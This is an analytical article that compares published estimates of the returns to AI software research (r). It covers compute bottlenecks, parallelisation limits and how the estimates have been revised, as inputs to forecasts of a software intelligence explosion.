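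In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, with 5% automation elsewhere, leads within six years to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite in the model. A lower r would delay the singularity even if growth still passed the threshold. In a model with a single technology, the time to the singularity is inversely proportional to how far the total exceeds 1, if β and the initial pace stay the same. A total of 1.10 would then take nearly three times as long as 1.27.

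The condition also leaves out the time it takes to manufacture better chips. Because chips provide most of the margin above 1, such delays could greatly affect the timing. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

### A limit on parallel research

Most of these models assume no limit on how much research can run in parallel, an assumption Ho and Whitfill criticised in the Jones law. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) works out how such a limit would affect a software intelligence explosion.

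Trammell adds a ceiling on the amount of research that can usefully run at once. In the notation of the Jones law, this gives

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · min(I, P)^λ

where P is the ceiling and min(I, P) is the smaller of I and P. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the number of AI researchers grows 10,000-fold. The ordinary law makes progress 100 times faster. If only 100 times the original workforce can work usefully in parallel, progress becomes only ten times faster.

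The ceiling can rise as technology improves. Trammell gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that a project can use more computing at once. What happens after full automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises, and there are three cases.

Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers once and the ceiling p times. When the ceiling is the limiting factor, growth is proportional to A^(pλ−β), so progress accelerates only if p × r is above 1. The table uses λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so r is 2.

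| How fast the ceiling rises | Result | Example | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input | The usual explosion | p = 1 | 0.84 |
| More slowly than research input, but fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research | A slower explosion | p = 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Only fast enough for steady exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before automation, but does not keep accelerating | p = 0.5 | 1 |

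An explosion still requires an r above 1, but that is no longer sufficient. With Forethought's r of 1.2, the ceiling would have to double at least 0.83 times for each doubling of efficiency. If it doubled only 0.5 times (p = 0.5), r would have to exceed 2, which is higher than most central estimates for AI software.

Past data provide little evidence about p. Trammell thinks the supply of researchers has usually been a tighter limit than the ability to coordinate them. If so, historical estimates of r come from periods when the coordination limit had no effect, and they can't show how fast that limit would rise if the workforce suddenly became thousands of times larger.

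The ceiling in AI research exists partly because some steps must be done in order and partly because researchers are hard to coordinate. AIs doing the research may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records immediately. Trammell expects this could produce a large one-time rise in the ceiling, but not remove it.

The argument applies mainly to gains from running more AI researchers. Smarter AI could still speed up research by choosing better experiments, as in the AI Futures Model. Trammell also mentions that AI teams could eventually think in more varied ways than human teams. The ceiling therefore matters more for forecasts in which progress comes mostly from extra copies than for those in which it comes from better judgement.

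Nobody has estimated p for AI research. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. At some group size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much that size depends on coordination.

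## Why the published numbers do not measure the same thing

Tadepalli's comparison of published values of r includes central estimates of 0.83, 1.07, 1.2, 1.26 and 1.89, which are based on different definitions. The 0.83 estimate is for a chess engine and counts tests as research input. The 1.2 estimate assumes a fixed stock of chips and includes the effect of AI systems becoming smarter. The 1.89 estimate is based on counts of papers from years when computing power was growing quickly.

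One expression captures most of the differences. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and labour and computing combine in the Cobb-Douglas form that Ho and Whitfill use. Progress then accelerates if

c · (1 − s) · λ/β > 1

Here s is the compute share, and c is the number of times the effective amount of research labour doubles when measured efficiency doubles once. Some published values of r are λ/β alone. Others include the factor 1 − s, and Forethought's final value also includes c. Anyone who compares a value that omits either factor with 1 is assuming that the omitted factor equals 1, often without saying so.

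### What counts as better software

If each AI researcher needs half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many, so c is 1 for running efficiency. Tadepalli is unusual in measuring running efficiency for language models. The main estimate comes from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with models anyone can download. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, efficiency grew 3.2-fold a year, a continuous rate of 1.17. Because this estimate covers few models and a short period, Tadepalli gives it half the weight and splits the other half equally between three measures of training efficiency. The table divides each rate by Tadepalli's growth rate for research staff, 0.86 a year.

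| Measure of efficiency | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Running language models | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Training language models | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training image classifiers | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training, only gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | 1.07 |

The figure of 0.09 comes from a study that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. Together these innovations made training 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but changes that help more in larger training runs account for a factor of about 2,700, leaving a factor of 2.6 for the rest. An r of 0.10 is probably too low for a company with a fixed stock of modern chips, because that stock is already large enough to benefit from new scale-dependent innovations. Epoch AI also raises this dependence on scale, and notes that some earlier analyses underestimated r because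 they assumed too slow a rate of software progress.

Developers can improve running efficiency by training a smaller model for longer. According to an estimate that Tadepalli cites, cutting running costs tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training computation. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have to take that computation from other uses. The price of a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, but much of that fall would not be available to such a company.

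Most estimates for AI use training efficiency, and nobody knows what c is for that measure. Chan and colleagues think a proper measure would combine training and running efficiency, but they do not know how to weigh the two. The vision estimate of 1.4 falls to 1 if better training only lets a company run more copies, in which case Forethought's figures imply a c of about 0.7. It stays at 1.4 if c is 1, as Chan and colleagues assume. It rises to 2.8 if c is 2, the value used in Forethought's main calculation, which measures software in equivalent extra copies of an AI and also counts greater capability.

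The reinforcement learning estimate is based on sample efficiency, which may not contribute to the feedback at all. Halving the number of video game frames used in training makes training twice as efficient if the computation per frame stays the same. But if extra computation per frame cancels out the saving, c is zero, however high the published r.

Tadepalli also measures a second kind of output, the share of research tasks that AI can do. In this model, some tasks always require people, and if the share of those tasks shrinks too slowly, it limits the rest of the research however many AI researchers there are. An explosion therefore requires two ratios to exceed 1. The ratio for efficiency is 1.07. The ratio for capability is the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles for each doubling of research, and its central value is 3.45.

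Tadepalli's calculation of the second ratio starts from METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The ratio's 95% interval is 0.60 to 8.22. Most other estimates of r assume full automation, so they have no equivalent ratio.

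### Whose effort counts

The same efficiency trend can give very different values of r depending on which group's staff growth it is divided by. Tadepalli divides a trend of 0.92 by the growth of staff at leading AI companies and gets 1.07. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, which would give an r of about 4.4.

Part of the gap arises because leading companies hire people who already work in the field. When a researcher moves to OpenAI from a smaller firm, the narrow count rises and the broad count stays the same. The correct count depends on how much the researcher contributed before the move. The narrow count gives that earlier work no weight, and the broad count gives it the same weight as work at OpenAI, so the correct figure is probably between the two.

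Counts of people also leave out computing. If computing grows faster than staff, dividing by staff growth alone makes r too high, because it credits people with progress that extra experiments made possible. Adding computing to Tadepalli's denominator raises input growth to about 1.15 a year and lowers r to 0.80. Holding computing fixed, as opposed to leaving it out of the denominator, also lowers r.

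Counts of papers or chess-engine tests can serve as a rough measure of all the inputs combined, because producing them takes both people and computing. Spending also covers all the inputs, but part of any increase goes to higher pay, which is why GATE's software r is 1.25 for research labour and 0.44 for research spending.

Davidson's definition, which uses cumulative research instead of current effort, is sure to match λ/β only if λ is 1. Otherwise, the number of software doublings depends on how cumulative research grows. With the exponents fitted to Stockfish, software doubles 0.83 times for each doubling of cumulative research if the number of tests per day keeps growing exponentially, but about 2.1 times (1/β) if the number of tests per day stays constant. Research input for AI has grown fast, so exponential growth is closer to the historical data.

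### All inputs or labour alone

The labour-only r is λ/β multiplied by 1 − s, where s is the compute share. For progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, λ/β has to exceed 2 if s is 0.5, and 3 if s is 0.67.

Forethought's central values imply a λ/β of 2.4 and a compute share of 0.5, which gives a labour-only r of 1.2. Using the same λ/β with Ho and Whitfill's compute share of 0.67 gives 0.8. A forecaster with the first r would expect progress to speed up, while one with the second would expect it to slow down. They disagree only about the compute share, so more data on past software progress would not settle their dispute. Ho and Whitfill's two values for language models, 1.89 and 0.63, are also based on a single λ/β.

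An estimate that counts only staff is neither λ/β nor labour-only r, so it needs an extra conversion step. If computing for experiments grew at 1.3 a year, as at OpenAI, Tadepalli's 1.07 corresponds to a λ/β of about 0.85 with a compute share, s, of 0.5, and about 0.80 with a share of 0.67. Multiplying these values by 1 − s gives a labour-only r of 0.43 and 0.27. Multiplying 1.07 by 1 − s instead would give 0.54 and 0.36, which are too high.

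### Past averages and the date of automation

An estimate of r from historical data is an average over the period the data cover, whereas Forethought's final value is for the time when AI takes over the research, after r has fallen.

A historical estimate of 1.89 for r and a forecast of about 1 need not conflict, because r may fall as software improves. The efficiency data for language models run from 2012 to 2023. Suppose r was 1.89 in the middle of that period and then fell by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement in software, the rate in Forethought's calculation. If efficiency kept doubling every 8.4 months, r would be about 1 by 2030.

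The numerator and denominator of an estimate may also cover different periods. Tadepalli acknowledges dividing an efficiency trend from April 2024 to November 2025 by staff growth since late 2022.

Staff counts are also becoming a worse measure of research input as AI does more of the work. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If a company doubles its staff in a year while AI tools double what each person gets done, research input grows fourfold. If software efficiency triples over the same year, the growth-rate ratio is 0.8, but dividing by staff growth alone would give 1.6. The historical estimates mostly avoid this problem because AI contributed little before 2025, but newer ones will have to measure AI labour directly.

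### Can labour replace computing?

The factor 1 − s is valid only if labour and computing combine in the Cobb-Douglas form. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by Whitfill and Wu tests this assumption by estimating the elasticity of substitution between the two. The paper also derives what progress needs in order to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. In the notation used here, the conditions are:

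| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for lasting acceleration | What to compare with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β | λ/β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − s) · λ > β | Labour-only r |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | Nothing, since r no longer matters |

If the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers is below 1, a fixed amount of computing limits total research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are. Near that limit, progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without any automation. If ideas don't get easier to find, progress would eventually slow whether r is 1.2 or 3.

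Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and computing for the research it wants to do. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company should shift towards computing, and the percentage rise in computing per employee is the elasticity:

log(computing / staff) = constant + σ · log(wage / price of computing)

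Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies increased computing per employee by an even larger factor. The estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour and computing look like good substitutes.

The other version of the calculation replaces raw computing with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. This elasticity cannot be negative, but the estimate is within one standard error of zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

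The table shows how the estimates change with the data and method.

| Data or method | Raw computing | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

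Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 and 2.58 is above it. The 0.89 estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, and the estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so both are compatible with an elasticity of exactly 1. The raw-computing version therefore gives weaker support for easy substitution than its main estimate alone does.

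The experiment-based version has a more basic problem, which is that no company publishes a full record of its research computing. Whitfill and Wu instead assume that it always equals a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and every year. It also puts training computing on both sides of the equation, which probably explains much of the very close fit (an R² of 0.98). Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

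They also give a reason to doubt the raw-computing version. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not change the elasticity, but doing so changes it completely. Neither version is good enough to decide between the rows of the first table, so it remains unclear whether r is the right quantity to look at. A 2026 METR research note on recursive self-improvement, which Whitfill co-wrote, says that the evidence for bottlenecks in computing, experiments or data is not overwhelming, and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

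### Davidson's reply

Davidson addressed the computing objection a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculates that with unlimited AI researchers but fixed computing, software could improve 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times as fast, if labour and computing start out equally important.

| Elasticity, σ | Maximum speed of progress, relative to today |
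|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no maximum |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Epoch AI cited a value of 0.7 for US manufacturing, which would limit progress to about six times its current speed. Davidson finds a limit below ten times implausible, because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, optimise every piece of code and run smaller experiments, which has no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

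Davidson also doubts that the industrial estimates apply to such a large change. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas automation could raise AI labour by several orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones, and they mostly cover short periods. Over decades, economies fit an elasticity of about 1, possibly because firms invent production methods that suit whatever has become abundant. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could adapt research methods in the same way within days or weeks.

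The essay also returns to Davidson's earlier point that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If the number of experiments grows as fast as the number of AI researchers, the condition for acceleration is λ/β > 1, regardless of the elasticity.

This argument fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms increase the effective compute for experiments and for training runs by the same proportion, so the number of such experiments does not change. Davidson replies that the number of these experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero if progress depends on experiments worldwide, but weaker evidence if most progress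 depends on a few leading companies, whose capacity for large experiments may have held steady.

Davidson concludes that the elasticity σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so computing would matter little early in an explosion and a great deal later. This describes the speed of progress better than its acceleration. Ten times as much labour makes progress 2.8 times faster if σ is 0.83, compared with 3.2 times if σ is 1, but at 0.83 each further increase in labour helps less. With Forethought's λ/β of 2.4, the labour-only r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 once labour has grown about fivefold if σ is 0.83, or about thirtyfold if σ is 0.91.

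Full automation could immediately exceed both figures. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's chips could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands of people. On these assumptions, progress would jump to a much higher speed and then gradually slow.

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite limited computing power at 10% to 40%. Here, an explosion means that effective training computation grows at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. This is a much stricter test than r exceeding 1, so the range does not contradict Forethought's estimate of about a 60% chance that r is above 1.

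### The estimates on one definition

The final table converts the estimates to labour-only r for measured efficiency. The conversion assumes Cobb-Douglas, sets c to 1 and treats r as constant after the period of the data. Setting c to 1 omits most of Forethought's upward adjustment for greater capability and for improvements after training. Multiplying by 2.9 to include both would raise the OpenAI value at a compute share of 0.5 from 0.51 to about 1.5, so a value below 1 in this table does not by itself rule out acceleration.

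The conversion treats counts of papers, authors and tests as measures of all inputs together. For staff counts, it adds computing growth of 1.3 a year. Greenblatt's value has an extra factor of 0.7 because his penalty for parallel research would also apply to extra copies of an AI. The chess and solver rows use an AI company's compute share, so they show what r would be if AI research had the same λ/β as those fields.

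Some estimates cannot be converted. The values for the US economy and for chips do not measure software. The reinforcement learning data count video game frames, with no consistent record of the computation used. Kokotajlo and Lifland use judgement to estimate the value of AI labour directly, without a separate figure for efficiency. Removing the adjustments from Forethought's estimate leaves only the vision estimate it started from, so its row adds no independent evidence.

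| Estimate | Output | Input | Published r | Labour-only r, compute share 0.5 | Labour-only r, compute share 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, US economy | Productivity | Research spending divided by wages | 0.32 | Not possible | Not possible |
| Bloom and colleagues, chips | Chip density | Research spending divided by wages | about 5 | Not possible | Not possible |
| Davidson, 2023 model | Training efficiency for vision, halved by judgement | Authors weighted by salary | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
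| Erdil and colleagues, Stockfish | Running efficiency, from ratings | Tests | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Erdil and colleagues, vision | Training efficiency | Authors | 1.44 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Erdil and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Sample efficiency | Authors | 1.58 | Not possible | Not possible |
| Erdil and colleagues, SAT solvers | Running efficiency, inferred from Moore's law | Authors | 3.54 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
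| Erdil and colleagues, linear programming | Running efficiency | Authors | 1.08 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Forethought, 2025 | Equivalent extra copies, at full automation | Labour, with computing fixed | 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Value of AI labour | Cumulative research | about 4 | Not possible | Not possible |
| Greenblatt | Efficiency at all stages of development | Labour and computing | 0.90, labour-only | 0.47 | 0.27 |
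| Ho and Whitfill, vision | Training efficiency | Papers | 1.26 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Training efficiency | Papers | 1.89 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | Training efficiency | Staff and computing | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Tadepalli | Running and training efficiency | Staff | 1.07 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

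## How the estimates compare and how they have been revised

Converting the estimates to one definition takes several assumptions, so most discussions quote the values as published. The table lists the published values by date. Their ranges differ in kind. Erdil and colleagues and Ho and Whitfill give 90% intervals, Tadepalli gives a 95% interval, and Davidson, Forethought and GATE give ranges set largely by judgement. The Stockfish range follows from the published standard error, and the Kokotajlo and Lifland range follows from their 80% range for how long people would need to get from the median to the best researcher.

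| Date | Source | Field or quantity | Central r | Range | Range relative to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Bloom and colleagues | US economy | 0.32 | none | – |
| 2020 | Bloom and colleagues | Chip density | about 5 | none | – |
| 2023 | Davidson | AI software, main model | 1.25 | 0.8–5 | across |
| 2023 | Davidson | AI software at full automation, appendix | about 2 | none | – |
| 2023 | Davidson | Hardware | 5.2 | none | – |
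| 2024 | Erdil and colleagues | Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | across |
| 2024 | Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | across |
| 2024 | Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | across |
| 2024 | Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | above |
| 2024 | Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | across |
| 2024 | Erdil and colleagues | US economy, full fit | 0.25 | none usable | – |
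| Early 2025 | Greenblatt | Language models, labour-only | 0.90 | none | – |
| March 2025 | GATE | AI software, per unit of labour | 1.25 | 0.4–4 | across |
| March 2025 | GATE | AI software, per unit of spending | 0.44 | 0.14–1.4 | across |
| March 2025 | Eth and Davidson | AI software, fixed chips | none | 0.5–2 | across |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Value of AI labour | about 4 | 1.3–17 | above |
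| August 2025 | Forethought | AI software at full automation | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | across |
| November 2025 | Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | across |
| November 2025 | Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 | across |
| November 2025 | Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | above |
| November 2025 | Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI | 0.96 | none | – |
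| April 2026 | Davidson and colleagues | AI software | about 1 | none | – |
| September 2026 | Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | about 1 | none | – |
| October 2026 | Tadepalli | Language models and vision | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | across |

Fifteen of the 24 entries have a range. Twelve of these ranges include 1, three lie entirely above it, and none lies entirely below it. Of the nine entries without a range, four are below 1, three are above it and two are about 1.

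The three ranges above 1 are among the least secure. The SAT estimate relies on a doubling time that nobody measured. Kokotajlo and Lifland combine a survey of eight researchers with a guess about how long the research would take. The interval for language models lies above 1 only if their efficiency doubled about every 8.4 months.

The count also depends on how r is defined. Dividing the endpoints of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals by three, to allow for a fixed stock of chips, would change the totals to 11 intervals that span the threshold, two above it and two below it.

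### A few datasets behind many estimates

Fifteen of the central values are above 1, but they provide far fewer than 15 independent pieces of evidence because some of the estimates share data. The next table shows which ones.

| Data | Estimates that use them |
|---|---|
| ImageNet results, with efficiency doubling every nine months | Both vision estimates, Forethought's 1.2, and one sixth of the weight in Tadepalli's efficiency figure |
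| 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 | Both of Ho and Whitfill's language-model estimates (papers and OpenAI), Cunningham and colleagues, and another sixth in Tadepalli's figure |
| Atari and simulated movement tasks | Both reinforcement learning estimates |
| Stockfish's tests and ratings | The chess estimate and GATE's λ |
| Bloom and colleagues' research spending | Both estimates for the US economy, the chip estimate, and Davidson's hardware value |
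| OpenAI's headcount | Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI estimate and Tadepalli |

Thirteen of the entries date from 2025 or 2026. Seven of these take their starting value, data or method from the 2024 survey by Erdil and colleagues: both GATE values, both Forethought estimates, and the three estimates that Ho and Whitfill based on paper counts. Another three use the efficiency trend that Ho and colleagues measured for language models. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho worked on both that study and the survey. The remaining three come from Greenblatt's rounded figures, Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey and guesses, and a deliberately cautious choice by Davidson and colleagues.

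*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the survey as the most detailed study of returns to software research. The paper calls the evidence inconclusive but recommends preparing for the possibility that returns are high enough for runaway growth.

Because the estimates share data, they can agree and still all be wrong. If the efficiency of language models grew 1.5-fold a year (the slow end of the updated range) instead of threefold, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI would fall from 0.96 to 0.35 and Cunningham and colleagues' from 1 to 0.37, so the two would still agree closely. Such errors do occur. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill found a bug in the code for the language-model study, though it made little difference to the results.

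Half of the weight in Tadepalli's efficiency figure comes from newer data, the price trend for graduate-level science questions. The 90% interval for that trend is a factor of 1.54 to 6.75 a year. Dividing by Tadepalli's growth rate for staff gives an r between 0.5 and 2.2, so the most independent recent evidence doesn't show whether r is above or below 1.

### What caused the revisions

Estimates of r can change because of new data, a new definition or a new judgement. Only new data make the later estimate better evidence about past progress.

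| Revision | Value of r | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | 2.5 to 1.25 | Judgement that ImageNet is unrepresentative |
| Davidson's 2023 appendix | 1.1 to about 3, then about 2 | Definition widened to include capability, then a judgement about computing |
| Davidson's model to Forethought's August 2025 paper | 1.25 to 1.2 | New data, a new definition and new judgements |
| Forethought to the 2026 growth model | 1.2 to about 1 | Cautious choice |
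| GATE, labour to spending | 1.25 to 0.44 | Definition of research input |
| Epoch AI on vision | 1.44 to 1.26 | Papers counted instead of authors |
| Epoch AI on reinforcement learning | 1.58 to about 1.2 | Papers counted instead of authors |
| Epoch AI on language models | no earlier value, then 1.89 | New data |
| Epoch AI on OpenAI | 0.96 to 0.32 | Definition changed to labour-only |

Davidson's main estimate moved only from 1.25 to 1.2 in two years, but both the starting value and the adjustments behind it changed. In 2023 Davidson started at 2.5 and halved it. In 2025 Forethought started at 1.4 and made five adjustments, which together multiply it by about 0.86. Halving the new starting value would have given 0.7, while applying the new adjustments to the old starting value would have given 2.1. New data lowered the starting value, and the smaller downward adjustment offset almost all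 of that drop, so the similarity of the two results is largely a coincidence.

The starting value of r fell even though the newer efficiency data showed faster progress. A nine-month doubling time corresponds to a continuous growth rate of 92% a year, compared with 52% for the 16-month doubling time Davidson had used. That change alone would have raised r by almost 80%. But research input grew by about 64% a year in the new author count, compared with 20% in the old one, which by itself would have cut r by more than two thirds.

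Davidson's estimates of the probability of acceleration have not changed much. The 2023 appendix gave a final estimate of 65%. Forethought's 2025 publications gave 30% to 60%, about 50%, and about 60%. A later check suggested an r of about 0.8, but Davidson doubted the result.

The revisions to Epoch AI's estimates for vision and reinforcement learning show how much r can change when effort is measured in a different but reasonable way. The efficiency trends stayed the same, so the revisions add no information about how fast software improved.

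Epoch AI's largest recent revision is to the rate of software progress. In an Epoch AI article in February 2026, Anson Ho raised his best guess from threefold to tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. The new figure covers all training, including the later stages that earlier estimates mostly missed. Ho writes that it should raise estimates of r several-fold. But when r is calculated as the growth-rate ratio, tenfold growth gives only about 2.1 times the r of threefold growth, because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly factor.

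Ho also gives reasons to doubt that the faster rate would continue with a fixed stock of chips. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, language models released almost six years apart, would differ about a millionfold in efficiency, yet their algorithms do not look that different. Part of the explanation may be better training data, including data produced by larger models. For example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, with about 3% of the training computation. But the 3% leaves out the computation used to train the larger model, and a company at the frontier has no larger model to learn from.

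Scale may explain another part. In one set of experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the advantage keeps growing in larger training runs, some of the measured progress came from building bigger computers. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so applying the result to the largest models means extrapolating to training runs about 100,000 times larger.

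After weighing these points, Ho considered a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, but he did not publish a new estimate of r. He gave about a 15% chance that software would become 100,000 times as efficient within a year. This is within Davidson's range of 10% to 40% for an explosion of that size, so the two disagree less about the outcome than one might expect from their arguments about r.

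### New estimates from the second half of 2026

Two new values appeared in the second half of 2026. In September, Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1. They assume that software efficiency, research staff and computing for experiments all triple each year, so

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

Since both inputs grow at the same rate, the compute share does not affect r. But estimates of staff growth in the cited sources range from twofold to threefold a year. If staff doubled each year, and staff and computing had equal weight, r would be about 1.2.

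In October, Tadepalli published the estimate of 1.07. In 200,000 simulated combinations of the uncertain inputs, r was above 1 in 56% of cases. For an explosion, Tadepalli's model also requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough, and both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The result is very sensitive to the rate of efficiency growth. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of cases where efficiency grew slowest and in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest.

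Chan and colleagues also discussed r in September, but they used Ho and Whitfill's values of 1.2 to 1.9. They point out that most estimates of r are too low because they leave out improvements made after a model's main training. They also note that computing grew rapidly throughout the period the data cover, which makes the estimates too high for a fixed stock of chips. No one has measured the size of either bias.

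### Recalculating r with newer growth rates

Ho and Whitfill's formula for OpenAI is easy to update. Its weakest input is the estimate of threefold yearly growth in efficiency, which is based on models published before 2024.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, compares models across many tests. Its main method finds sixfold growth a year, with 95% intervals that run from 2 to 50 across different families of models. Epoch AI lists two other results from the same study, tenfold and twentyfold. With sixfold growth and the original inputs,

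r = ln 6 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 1.56

Doubling the yearly growth factor moves the estimate from just below 1 to well above it. But multiplying by labour's share of about a third gives a labour-only r of about 0.5.

Newer figures for computing make less difference. According to a November 2026 item on Epoch AI's page *Our latest work*, spending on computing is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The next table combines these spending growth rates with different rates of efficiency growth. It keeps OpenAI's original staff growth and the compute share of 0.67, and shows the labour-only r in brackets.

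| Efficiency growth per year | Computing grows 3-fold (OpenAI, 2026 figure) | Computing grows 3.7-fold (Ho and Whitfill) | Computing grows 4-fold (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.68 (0.22) | 0.60 (0.20) | 0.57 (0.19) |
| 3 times | 1.08 (0.36) | 0.96 (0.32) | 0.91 (0.30) |
| 6 times | 1.76 (0.58) | 1.56 (0.51) | 1.48 (0.49) |
| 10 times | 2.27 (0.75) | 2.00 (0.66) | 1.90 (0.63) |
| 20 times | 2.95 (0.97) | 2.60 (0.86) | 2.48 (0.82) |
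| 50 times | 3.85 (1.27) | 3.40 (1.12) | 3.24 (1.07) |

Switching between the two companies' figures changes r by less than a fifth, while varying efficiency growth across its range changes it more than fivefold. The labour-only r stays below 1 at every efficiency growth rate up to twentyfold, so faster software progress doesn't settle the dispute over computing. Someone who accepts a compute share of two thirds can also accept the sixfold figure and still expect progress to slow on a fixed stock of chips.

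These calculations use spending, which understates how fast computing grew, because chips became cheaper to use. Cunningham and colleagues recommend subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of spending, but say that no existing price index suits AI research. Tadepalli cites an estimate that each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing every year. Adjusting for this would lower the sixfold estimate to about 1.5 with OpenAI's figure and 1.3 with Anthropic's. Total spending may also grow at a different rate from research spending, since the companies also need computing to serve customers.

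Not all recent measurements show faster progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, which gives an r of 0.81 with Ho and Whitfill's inputs. GPT-2 is a low target by current standards, and this figure would barely reflect gains that appear only in large training runs. The figure could therefore understate progress in the most advanced systems, but it also includes fewer gains that depended on growth in computing power.

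Price trends need even more care because some of the savings come from cheaper hardware, pricing and extra training computation rather than better software. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI was becoming 13 times cheaper every year. Putting 13 into the formula would give an r of about 2.2, but a company with a fixed stock of chips could not obtain all of those savings through better software.

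### Why AI assistance complicates new estimates

The newer growth rates also cover a period in which AI did more of the research, which headcounts don't measure. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of working days on which contributors to its code completed a very large piece of work rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to mid-2026. If the number of contributors had stayed the same, a headcount would show no growth in research input.

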